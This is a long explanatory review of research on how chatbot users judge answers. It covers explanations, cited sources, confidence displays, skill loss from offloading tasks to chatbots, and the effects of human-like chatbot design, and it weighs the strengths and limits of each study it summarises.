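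The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. When 27 students saw an AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left their accuracy about the same (48.8%) but made them more confident. Words may be a poor way to explain a pattern of shapes. The puzzle explanations also came from other systems, including an older language model, so the result on logic questions could be better partly because a better system wrote those explanations.

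Explanations also add little when people can already judge the answer. In a small test by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working.

Layout can make the same reasoning easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people solutions to school maths problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. People detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary text and 85.6% with the best format, a diagram that linked each step to the next. They were also slightly faster with the diagram, taking 58 seconds per question instead of 65. However, nine in ten of the prepared solutions contained a mistake, so participants had far more reason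 to be suspicious than a chatbot's users normally do.

Asking people which format of explanation they like is a poor way to choose one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with mistakes planted in some of it. The most popular format presented a plan and then the steps carrying it out, but people located only 57% of the mistakes in it, compared with 95% in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised more false alarms (19% against 8%). Each format received fewer than 50 judgements of flawed reasoning, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

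Developers can also train a model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by asking people whether a person or an AI had written a text. People were right 63.8% of the time with explanations from a model trained on human decisions, compared with 50.2% with no explanation and 51% to 55% with five other kinds of explanation. Another language model, used in place of the human participants, was right 76.4% of the time with ordinary explanations that had left people close to chance. The researchers suspect that this model could already recognise AI-written text, so a developer who tested explanations only on other models could badly overestimate how much they help people.

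## Do sources and statements of uncertainty help users?

Users given an explanation have to judge an argument, whereas a source lets them check the answer elsewhere. A statement of uncertainty can show them when checking is worth the effort. Sources and statements of uncertainty can both mislead, because the linked page may not support the claim and the chatbot may express confidence in a wrong answer.

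### What people do in recorded conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations run up to October 2025, and users had either shared them publicly or donated them to research. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classed 28.7% of these user messages as either checking (asking the chatbot for evidence or confirmation) or challenging (disputing the answer).

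Of the same answers, 31.9% invoked an outside authority such as "research" or "experts", while only 1.33% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller. A human reviewer found that about a third of the flagged phrases did not invoke an authority, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. The second figure counts only web addresses in the saved text. These appeared in 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, a search engine built around citing sources, so the count almost certainly misses many links that users saw.

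Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without particular cues, controlling for topic, length and model. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.83 times as high when an answer included a refusal, 1.47 times with a disclaimer, 1.23 times with a suggestion to verify the answer and 1.10 times with words of uncertainty such as "might". The cues were mostly associated with challenging to a similar degree. Only words of uncertainty were reliably associated more with checking than with challenging. That difference was small except in technical help, where they were associated with more checking and less challenging.

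These findings don't show that the cues made people check, because a chatbot may hedge most on subjects where users already have doubts. The features of an answer also predicted the user's response poorly, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, they questioned at least 70% of the answers.

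The records also contain only messages, so a user who opened a link, rang the benefits office and then moved on counts as accepting the answer, as does a user who privately disbelieved it. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the user is asking the same system that made the claim, and the researchers did not test whether the user ended up with the right answer. The 28.7% measures visible questioning and could be far from the share of answers that people verify.

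### Whether the linked page supports the claim

The largest recent audits cover Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of these summaries in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split them into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention most of these, but they contradicted 2.7% of all claims.

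Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the cited statements they could check, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. One summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

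The two audits' results differ partly because their questions differed. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport, while Agnoli and colleagues used health questions that were long and often complicated. The audits also used different software to judge whether sources supported claims. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues considered only the pages cited for that claim. The stricter test is closer to the experience of a user who clicks the link beside a sentence.

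Neither audit covered chatbots, which may do better or worse. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI research tools that write long reports and found that 40% to 80% of their citations were accurate, but companies have since updated many of these products.

A statement can be well supported by its source and still be false. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against criteria written by physicians, and found that a summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. Summaries without citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers suggest that the model may write an answer mostly from its training and then look for pages that seem to match. If so, the links are another kind of supporting explanation.

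Checking every link would also take a long time. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer and Gemini 7.3. At a minute per source, checking one ChatGPT answer would take about 15 minutes.

### Links raise trust before anyone opens them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some people saw citations taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

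Participants moved the mouse over a citation number to see the web address for only 9.77% of the cited answers. When they did this and the links were random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). Seeing the address may have removed the unearned trust, although the people who looked may already have been suspicious.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search results to 4,927 American adults. Adding links made people trust the results more and made them more willing to share them, whether or not the links were valid.

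These studies measured stated trust, not reliance. In the experiment with the invented chatbot Theta, sources made people agree less often with wrong answers, but most of Theta's links led to accurate pages. Links probably help when they lead to good evidence and some people open them. Otherwise, they probably mainly make the answer look better.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

Showing users exactly which passage supports which claim can reduce the work of checking. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for scientific papers. It splits the chatbot's answer and the papers into separate claims, marks which of the answer's claims the papers support, and lists relevant claims that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations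 that opened the source passage.

With PaperTrail, their trust in the language model was lower (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22). Their reliance hardly changed. The study measured it as the similarity between the draft and the edited version, where 1 means that the person changed nothing:

**Reliance** = 1 − words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version

The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had been told to aim for about 20 minutes per draft, the system was slow, and they found PaperTrail harder to use. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

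The formula counts changed words, whether or not the changes were improvements. Someone who verified every claim in a good draft and left it alone would get the same score as someone who never read it. The study therefore found that lower trust did not lead to more editing, but it did not measure whether people corrected more of the mistakes. With only 26 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

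### What a confidence figure should mean

Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. But good calibration alone does not make a chatbot's confidence useful, as three imaginary chatbots show. Each answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| Chatbot | Stated confidence | Result |
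|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | Overconfident by 10 points |
| B | 80% on every answer | Perfectly calibrated, but every answer looks equally doubtful |
| C | 95% on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which 4 are right | Perfectly calibrated, and most of the mistakes are in a small group |

A user of chatbot C can find 16 of the 20 mistakes by checking only the 20 doubtful answers. A user of chatbot B who checked 20 answers at random would find about four. Users therefore need a chatbot's stated confidence to be lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong, as well as being right on average.

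*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, reports that they are often overconfident, even when their accuracy is questionable. Newer models may be better calibrated.

### Ways to measure and show uncertainty

Developers can measure uncertainty in several ways, each with its own weakness. The methods below draw on *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026).

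| What users see | How the system produces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number, such as "85% confident" | The developer instructs the model to add a figure to its answer | The model generates the figure as text, and it is often too high |
| A phrase, such as "probably" | The model writes the phrase itself, or software converts a number into words | People disagree about what such phrases mean |
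| Highlighted words | Software reads the probability the model gave each word as it wrote | A word can be improbable just because a synonym would have done as well |
| Disagreement between answers | The system asks the same question repeatedly and compares the meanings | A model can repeat the same mistake every time |

For highlighted words, the calculation has to allow for words that the model writes in several pieces. The software averages the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities and converts the average back into a probability:

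**Uncertainty of a word** = 1 − exp(average log probability of its pieces)

If a drug's name has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the uncertainty is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 40%. Agreement between answers is simpler to calculate. If seven of ten answers give a waiting period of twelve weeks and three give something else, the system might report 70% agreement.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) favours expressing uncertainty with phrases such as "probably", because people are used to hearing them from one another and don't normally ask for a confidence score. Phrases also work in spoken replies, which can't use highlighting.

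### How users respond to uncertainty

In an early experiment in 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but…". An impersonal version, which attributed the uncertainty to the situation rather than the speaker, worked less well. The first-person wording, which helped more, also made the system sound more like a person.

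Later results are less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were wrong half the time. Some people saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or highlighted words. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no measure. Those who saw scores for each step searched the web and opened links less, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking the answers themselves. No display made people's answers significantly more accurate.

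The researchers deliberately kept scores that were high for wrong answers, because real systems produce them. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of the uncertainty displays that a developer could easily have added to that model, which is now old, but it gives little evidence of what well-calibrated scores would do.

In Li and Aral's experiment, however, highlighting lowered trust even when it marked text as high-confidence. The two results are compatible, because Li and Aral asked how credible people found text on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, while the other study recorded which medical answers people chose.

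*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Each of 5,151 American chatbot users saw one screenshot of a conversation about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers attached high- and low-confidence labels to both right and wrong answers. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence labels therefore changed people's ratings as much as correctness did, even though they carried no information about correctness.

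The effect was small, and the study measured users' impressions rather than their decisions, but it still suggests that users will follow a badly calibrated confidence label about as readily as a well-calibrated one. The format mattered little, although people trusted answers with a percentage slightly less than answers labelled "high confidence" or "low confidence".

Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight young people show one reason why percentages are hard to use. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was correct, or that the answer was an 85% match with its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

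### General and specific warnings

Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes, and some experiments suggest that such notices can work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research in which simple, persistent disclaimers were effective, and Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which statements about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. However, a common objection is that users soon stop noticing these notices, and people in a short experiment may read one that they would ignore after seeing it every day for a year. Biswas and Lin's study does not settle this, because its disclaimers were part of particular answers rather than displayed permanently.

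Even people who read a permanent notice can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears beside both, as chatbot B's constant 80% does.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked what a confidence rating was based on. They preferred an extract from the source to a bare link because it took less work to check. One suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold with a request to fact-check them. In the experiment, people rated answers highest for giving them enough information to judge accuracy when the answers combined sources with a sentence about how far those sources agreed. The difference was small, at 3.50 out of 5 compared with 3.34 for the lowest-rated display.

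For the warehouse supervisor in Germany, a usable warning might be: "Before you resign, ask the employment agency whether your manager's behaviour counts as good cause." This identifies the doubtful point, whom to ask and when, without casting doubt on the rest of the answer. But it works only if the system can detect which point is doubtful. If the model is overconfident, its answer may include the warning about good cause but also give a wrong waiting period with no warning.

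## Do people lose skills when a chatbot does the work?

A user who already knows something about unemployment benefit can notice when a chatbot states the wrong waiting period, even if it gives no warning. People get much of this knowledge by doing things themselves, and a chatbot gives them fewer chances to do so. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a tool, as people have long done with shopping lists, calculators and search engines. People usually do better while they have the tool, but may do worse without it than if they had never used it.

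### How offloading could cost a skill

The simplest way people can lose skills is by not practising them. Someone who has a chatbot write every letter of complaint never finds out which parts are hard to write. Relying on a chatbot could also change how much effort people expect a task to take. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that once a chatbot has finished several tasks in seconds, unaided work feels slower and harder, so people hand over the next task sooner. They also suggest that people lose track of what they can do, because they learn this only by trying. Someone who has just read a clear solution can easily believe they would have found it themselves.

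Much offloading is harmless. Few people suffer because their phone stores phone numbers, and an accountant who has done the books by hand for twenty years can probably let software add up the columns. The risk is greater for people who have not learned the skill yet. An adult who is rusty at fractions can refresh what they once knew, which is not possible for a child who never learned them. Some medical educators call this failure to learn a skill in the first place "never-skilling". Most experiments with chatbots test whether people learn something new, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about the loss of existing skills.

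### Ten minutes of help, then none

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could get an answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on the answers and people could skip any problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The session took about 13 minutes.

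The table shows how people did on the final three problems of each experiment, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | Solved, after using the chatbot | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using the chatbot | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions result is unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the chatbot group. If everyone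 excluded had failed all three final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

For the corrected version, the researchers gave 667 people three easy problems before anyone had the chatbot, and excluded those who solved none. The two groups then lost similar shares of people (11.7% and 12.9%). The gap in solved problems was 6 points, down from 17, or about one extra failure for every six people. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily account for the difference in skipping. The better experiment therefore supports the claim that people did slightly worse on their own after using the chatbot, but gives little support to the claim that they gave up more.

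Even the six points may not all reflect lost skill. One of the three final problems was also in the practice set, so people in the control group had already worked through it themselves. Their instructions also recommended using pen and paper and taking their time, but the chatbot group didn't get this advice.

In the reading experiment, 201 people answered questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance test. One group had the chatbot for five questions, and then everyone answered three alone. The gap between the groups was larger in this experiment, both in questions skipped and in correct answers. Adults are very unlikely to have become worse readers in ten minutes. More probably, the people who lost the chatbot tried less hard, either because the work now felt harder or because they were annoyed to lose it and would be paid the same anyway. Someone with a job to keep might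 respond differently. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts an hour.

### Who asks for answers

In the corrected fractions experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who had not used the chatbot. These differences alone do not establish that asking for answers caused the lower scores or that asking for hints is safe.

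The non-users' results are a reason to doubt this, because they scored 12 points higher than the control group although neither group had any help. The chatbot can't explain that difference, so the non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Likewise, the people who asked for answers were probably less able or less motivated than average. All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but a test that short would miss many differences. The people who asked for answers fell 11 points below their own starting score while the control group stayed level, which is some evidence of harm. But people who never meant to try hard would also fall behind as the problems got harder.

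The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which Wu, Belem and colleagues gave 124 people puzzles that involved ordering six objects according to five rules. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some people could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object but slightly lowered their score. The button stood in for an AI and was always right. People who spent more of the time working alone before they pressed it improved more. Each extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards, but the number of presses was unrelated to improvement.

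Wu and colleagues describe this as an association, because people chose how long to think. The researchers did randomly assign whether help was available and what it cost, and this made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Afterwards, people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none.

### Programmers and pupils

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) by using it to complete two tasks. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. This half did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and on a quiz afterwards, taken without help, they scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference the researchers give as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Shen and Tamkin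 think the programmers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and again people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

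Bastani, Bastani and colleagues avoided that problem in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) by assigning different chatbots to different classes. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and others had a version instructed to protect learning, which gave hints but not the answer.

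Pupils with the ordinary chatbot had practice grades 48% higher than those of pupils without one, but their grades on a later exam were 17% lower. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the hint-giving version had practice grades 127% higher, but their exam grades only matched those of pupils who had practised alone. The hints removed most of the harm but added no benefit. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, which fits the worry that people who offload work find it harder to judge their own ability. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a more accurate model might not help, because pupils can copy right answers as easily as wrong ones.

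### Why the tutoring trials disagree

Several larger trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary schools and universities. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes one in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,379 students at an American university. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers tools that lecturers designed for their own courses.

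The researchers report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. The last column converts each result into the new percentile rank of a student who would otherwise be in the middle, at the 50th percentile.

| Trial | How students got the tutor | Effect in standard deviations | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teacher-led maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 | 60th |
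| Tennessee | One click away during remedial maths, over two years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | 52nd or 53rd |
| One American university | Available alongside the course | −0.37 | 36th |
| 19 universities | Lecturers' own designs | +0.32 | 63rd |

In a trial in Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Google's Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a full solution in about 2% of its messages. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google helped run the trial, though an outside organisation wrote and administered the tests. The comparison classes had their usual lessons, so some of the gain may come from the pair work and discussion rather than the chatbot.

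In Tennessee, the tutor was Khanmigo, designed by the education charity Khan Academy to coach pupils without giving answers. Most pupils seldom used it. The typical pupil sent it a message on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Pupils' gains were about what earlier research on Khan Academy's exercises without AI would predict. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that pupils won't seek out AI tutoring, but their low use makes it weak evidence about the tutoring's effects.

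At the American university, students whose classes had the tutor were much less active on the course website (by 0.90 standard deviations), and the researchers suggest that the tutor displaced other ways of studying. A student who gets an explanation from a tutor has less reason to open the website, so lower activity doesn't necessarily mean less work. But the lower grades suggest that the tutor was a worse way to study than what it replaced. Grades fell by 0.37 when comparing classes within the same course. Across all courses they fell by 0.29, which chance could more easily explain.

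Students seem to have gained most where teachers built the work around the tutor, and least where students could ignore it or use it in place of the course. This is plausible but unproven, because the trials also differed in subject, age, country and type of test.

Restricting access to an AI tutor doesn't always help students learn. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports an experiment with 334 university students. Those who could consult an AI tutor throughout a study session scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the test than those who first had to study alone. The unrestricted group tended to turn to the tutor when they got stuck. Wu and colleagues' finding about independent effort might have suggested the opposite result.

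### Evidence over months

The closest thing to evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from medicine, and it does not involve a chatbot. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

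If the AI caused that drop, experienced doctors became worse at an important task within a few months. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The task, watching a screen for something a machine usually marks, is also more like supervising automated equipment than asking for advice.

The long-term evidence on chatbots is weaker. ZURB, a design company, summarises a study that followed nearly 27,000 Chinese pupils for six months. The AI users' homework scores rose by 18% and their homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45, but they scored 20% lower on monthly exams than pupils who did not use AI. Pupils who were already struggling may have been more likely to use AI, so the 20% could greatly overstate the harm. The Tennessee trial lasted two years and found small gains, but participants used the chatbot so little that the trial could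 hardly have revealed a loss of skill.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

People once complained that calculators would erode skills too, and few adults now regret that they can't do long division. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally got better at working on paper as well, except in the fourth grade. Calculators were safe because those pupils were still learning arithmetic, whereas a chatbot that does all of a pupil's homework takes the place of that learning.

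Liu, Christian and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that fractions lead to algebra, and reading to critical reasoning, so a child who skips the easier skill can't reach the harder one. This argument is persuasive for children but less so for the adults in their experiments, most of whom will never need fractions for anything a calculator can't do.

Mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed with a chatbot than with a calculator or satellite navigation. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and a driver who follows bad directions soon finds out. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, gets some wrong, and may give advice whose results take years to appear. If nothing else will reveal a mistake, the user needs enough skill to notice it.

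Supervising a chatbot often takes less skill than doing the task. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will have less need to remember the exact form of each command, but will still have to read code, find faults in it and understand the ideas behind it. Their quiz tested these abilities, so the programmers with the assistant learned less of what they would need to supervise it. One counter-argument is that a second AI system may soon find most faults better than a person can, which would make the programmer's own ability matter less. In other cases the user needs no expertise, as when the warehouse supervisor rings the employment agency about the twelve-week wait.

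He can't ring anyone to find out whether two more years under his manager would be worse for him than three months without pay. The woman whose partner cancelled their weekend has no authority to consult on whether "a pattern of disrespect" is a fair description. Both could take advice, but they would need their own judgement to recognise bad advice, and they probably keep that judgement partly by using it. None of these experiments tested whether people get worse at such decisions after handing them to a chatbot. A test would be hard to design because, unlike fraction problems, decisions about a marriage or a job have no answer key.

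## What does human-like design do to users?

People bring decisions about a marriage or a job to a chatbot partly because using it feels like talking to someone. Developers encourage that feeling with human-like design, such as a name or a sympathetic tone, but the reaction to ELIZA suggests that users' own habits and needs also contribute to it.

### Why people treat machines as social partners

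In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues asked experienced computer users to take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own performance. People who rated the computer on the same machine gave it higher ratings than those who used a different machine or paper, much as people are kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion. Participants denied having been polite. Nass and colleagues concluded that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, an idea known as "computers are social actors".

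The effect may fade as a technology becomes familiar. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports a direct replication in which people were no longer polite to a desktop computer. The paper suggests that only new technology produces the effect, though the original result may also have been less solid than it seemed. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues than desktop computers. This is reasonable, but the failed replication can't confirm it because it tested desktop computers, not chatbots.

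Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a more general explanation in *On seeing human* (2007), arguing that three things make people more likely to anthropomorphise.

The first is the knowledge people already have about humans. They know far more about other people than about machines, so they use that knowledge to interpret anything that resembles a person. A chatbot's fluent prose gives them plenty of reason to interpret it this way.

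People also need to predict what things around them will do. *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies in which people anthropomorphised more when they had a stronger need to understand and control their surroundings, for instance because something seemed unpredictable. People may therefore anthropomorphise a chatbot more if it answers the same question differently on a second try.

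The third factor is the need for company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that people with a stronger desire for social connection anthropomorphised a companion chatbot more. Lonelier people did not, so the desire for company may matter more than loneliness. Over 21 days, using the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health overall. Those who anthropomorphised it more reported larger effects on their relationships, but this correlation doesn't show that anthropomorphism caused them.

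Knowing how a chatbot works does nothing about the wish for company, which may be why such knowledge protects users only partly.

### The cues

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, list 19 features that can make an AI system seem human. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, looked for similar features in six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the companion service Replika. The main kinds of feature are as follows.

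| Kind of cue | Example | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of feeling or experience | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" | An inner life |
| Name and face | A human name, or a picture of a person | A particular individual |
| Voice | Realistic, fluent speech | Someone present |
| Timing | A "typing" icon, or text that appears gradually | Thought |
| Humour and opinions | A joke, or a stated dislike of pop music | A personality |
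| Warmth | "I'm here for you" | Care |
| Memory of the user | A mention of a band the user once praised | A shared history |

Developers choose some human-like features, such as the name and the voice. Others come from the training text, in which people describe their own lives. *All Too Human?* cites an analysis of dialogues that developers commonly use for training, which found that about a fifth contained statements that would sound human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

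Some cues also have a practical purpose. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, so showing the text as it arrives saves the user a wait. Bhat and Long instead regard gradually appearing text as a simulation of thought, because they believe the system usually has the whole reply almost at once. Even when the display is meant to save time, it may look like deliberation.

The cues that make a chatbot seem human may differ from those that make people trust it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people talked to versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and competence. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest increased perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points on a 7-point scale and trust by 0.6. The same change in competence increased trust by 2.3 points but had no clear effect on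 human-likeness. Most of these gains came between the lowest and middle levels, so a chatbot that is already fairly warm may gain little from extra warmth. The participants were mostly students, and the lowest level of competence was probably worse than any real product would offer.

Human-like language can also raise expectations that the system then fails to meet. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites research in which using "I" and emotional language made a system seem more credible, but users were angrier and less satisfied when such a system failed.

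What other people write about AI, such as a news report that a model "understands", could have a similar effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found no meaningful difference between the effects of human-like and neutral descriptions of language models. Most of its individual comparisons were inconclusive, so a small effect remains possible.

### How human-like design could cause harm

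*All Too Human?*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that human-like design leads to harm mainly through trust and emotional attachment. It accepts that users should trust a system as far as its abilities warrant, but objects to developers encouraging trust through a feeling of closeness, which doesn't show whether the system is accurate or acts in the user's interests.

Human-like design could harm users' well-being. Users who treat a chatbot as a friend may feel betrayed when it suddenly produces nonsense. If it claims to be lonely, they may feel guilty for leaving and keep going back to check on it. They may also confide in it during a crisis and get an unsuitable reply.

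Users lose some autonomy if they adopt a chatbot's views, or let it decide for them, because they are fond of it. This can happen even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate them. Users also risk their privacy when they tell a chatbot things they would normally tell only a partner or close friend. The company receives that information, and the user may not be able to take it back.

The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence concerns robots, voice assistants and companion apps, which may affect people differently from a general-purpose chatbot. The paper also describes human-like features as unlikely to cause harm on their own, and its wider predictions, such as people giving up on difficult human relationships, as hypothetical.

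Bhat and Long argue that users can be misled even when they know what a chatbot is. They distinguish emotional plausibility, the impression that a system understands how the user feels, from emotional truth, the user's recognition that it has no feelings. They cite a study in which middle-school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while accepting that it was artificial. They call this mismatch between the user's feelings and the facts "affective misinformation". A participant who spent a month with the companion chatbot Day likewise told Yun and colleagues that it had "a mind of its own".

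One objection is that a user who knows the facts hasn't been misinformed. Readers cry over characters in novels without believing the characters exist, and nobody considers those readers deceived. Bhat and Long could reply that novels don't usually give the reader advice. If feeling understood makes users follow advice or reveal secrets, the feeling matters even when their beliefs are correct. But their study can't show whether this happens, because no users took part. One researcher sent each chatbot ten prompts and noted its features.

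### Two experiments in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested some of these claims on 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, usually about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions. Afterwards, about 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

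Despite the striking figure for consciousness, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned it when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Instead, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's grasp of their point of view and 23% its speed. The researchers suggest that asking directly about consciousness may prompt people to agree. Some people may also have taken "conscious" to mean something like "attentive".

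The answers to the open question don't rule out such a belief, though. People were asked what had given them their impression, and they can observe a fast reply but not consciousness. The percentages are also approximate, because a language model sorted the answers into categories that the human coders often disagreed on.

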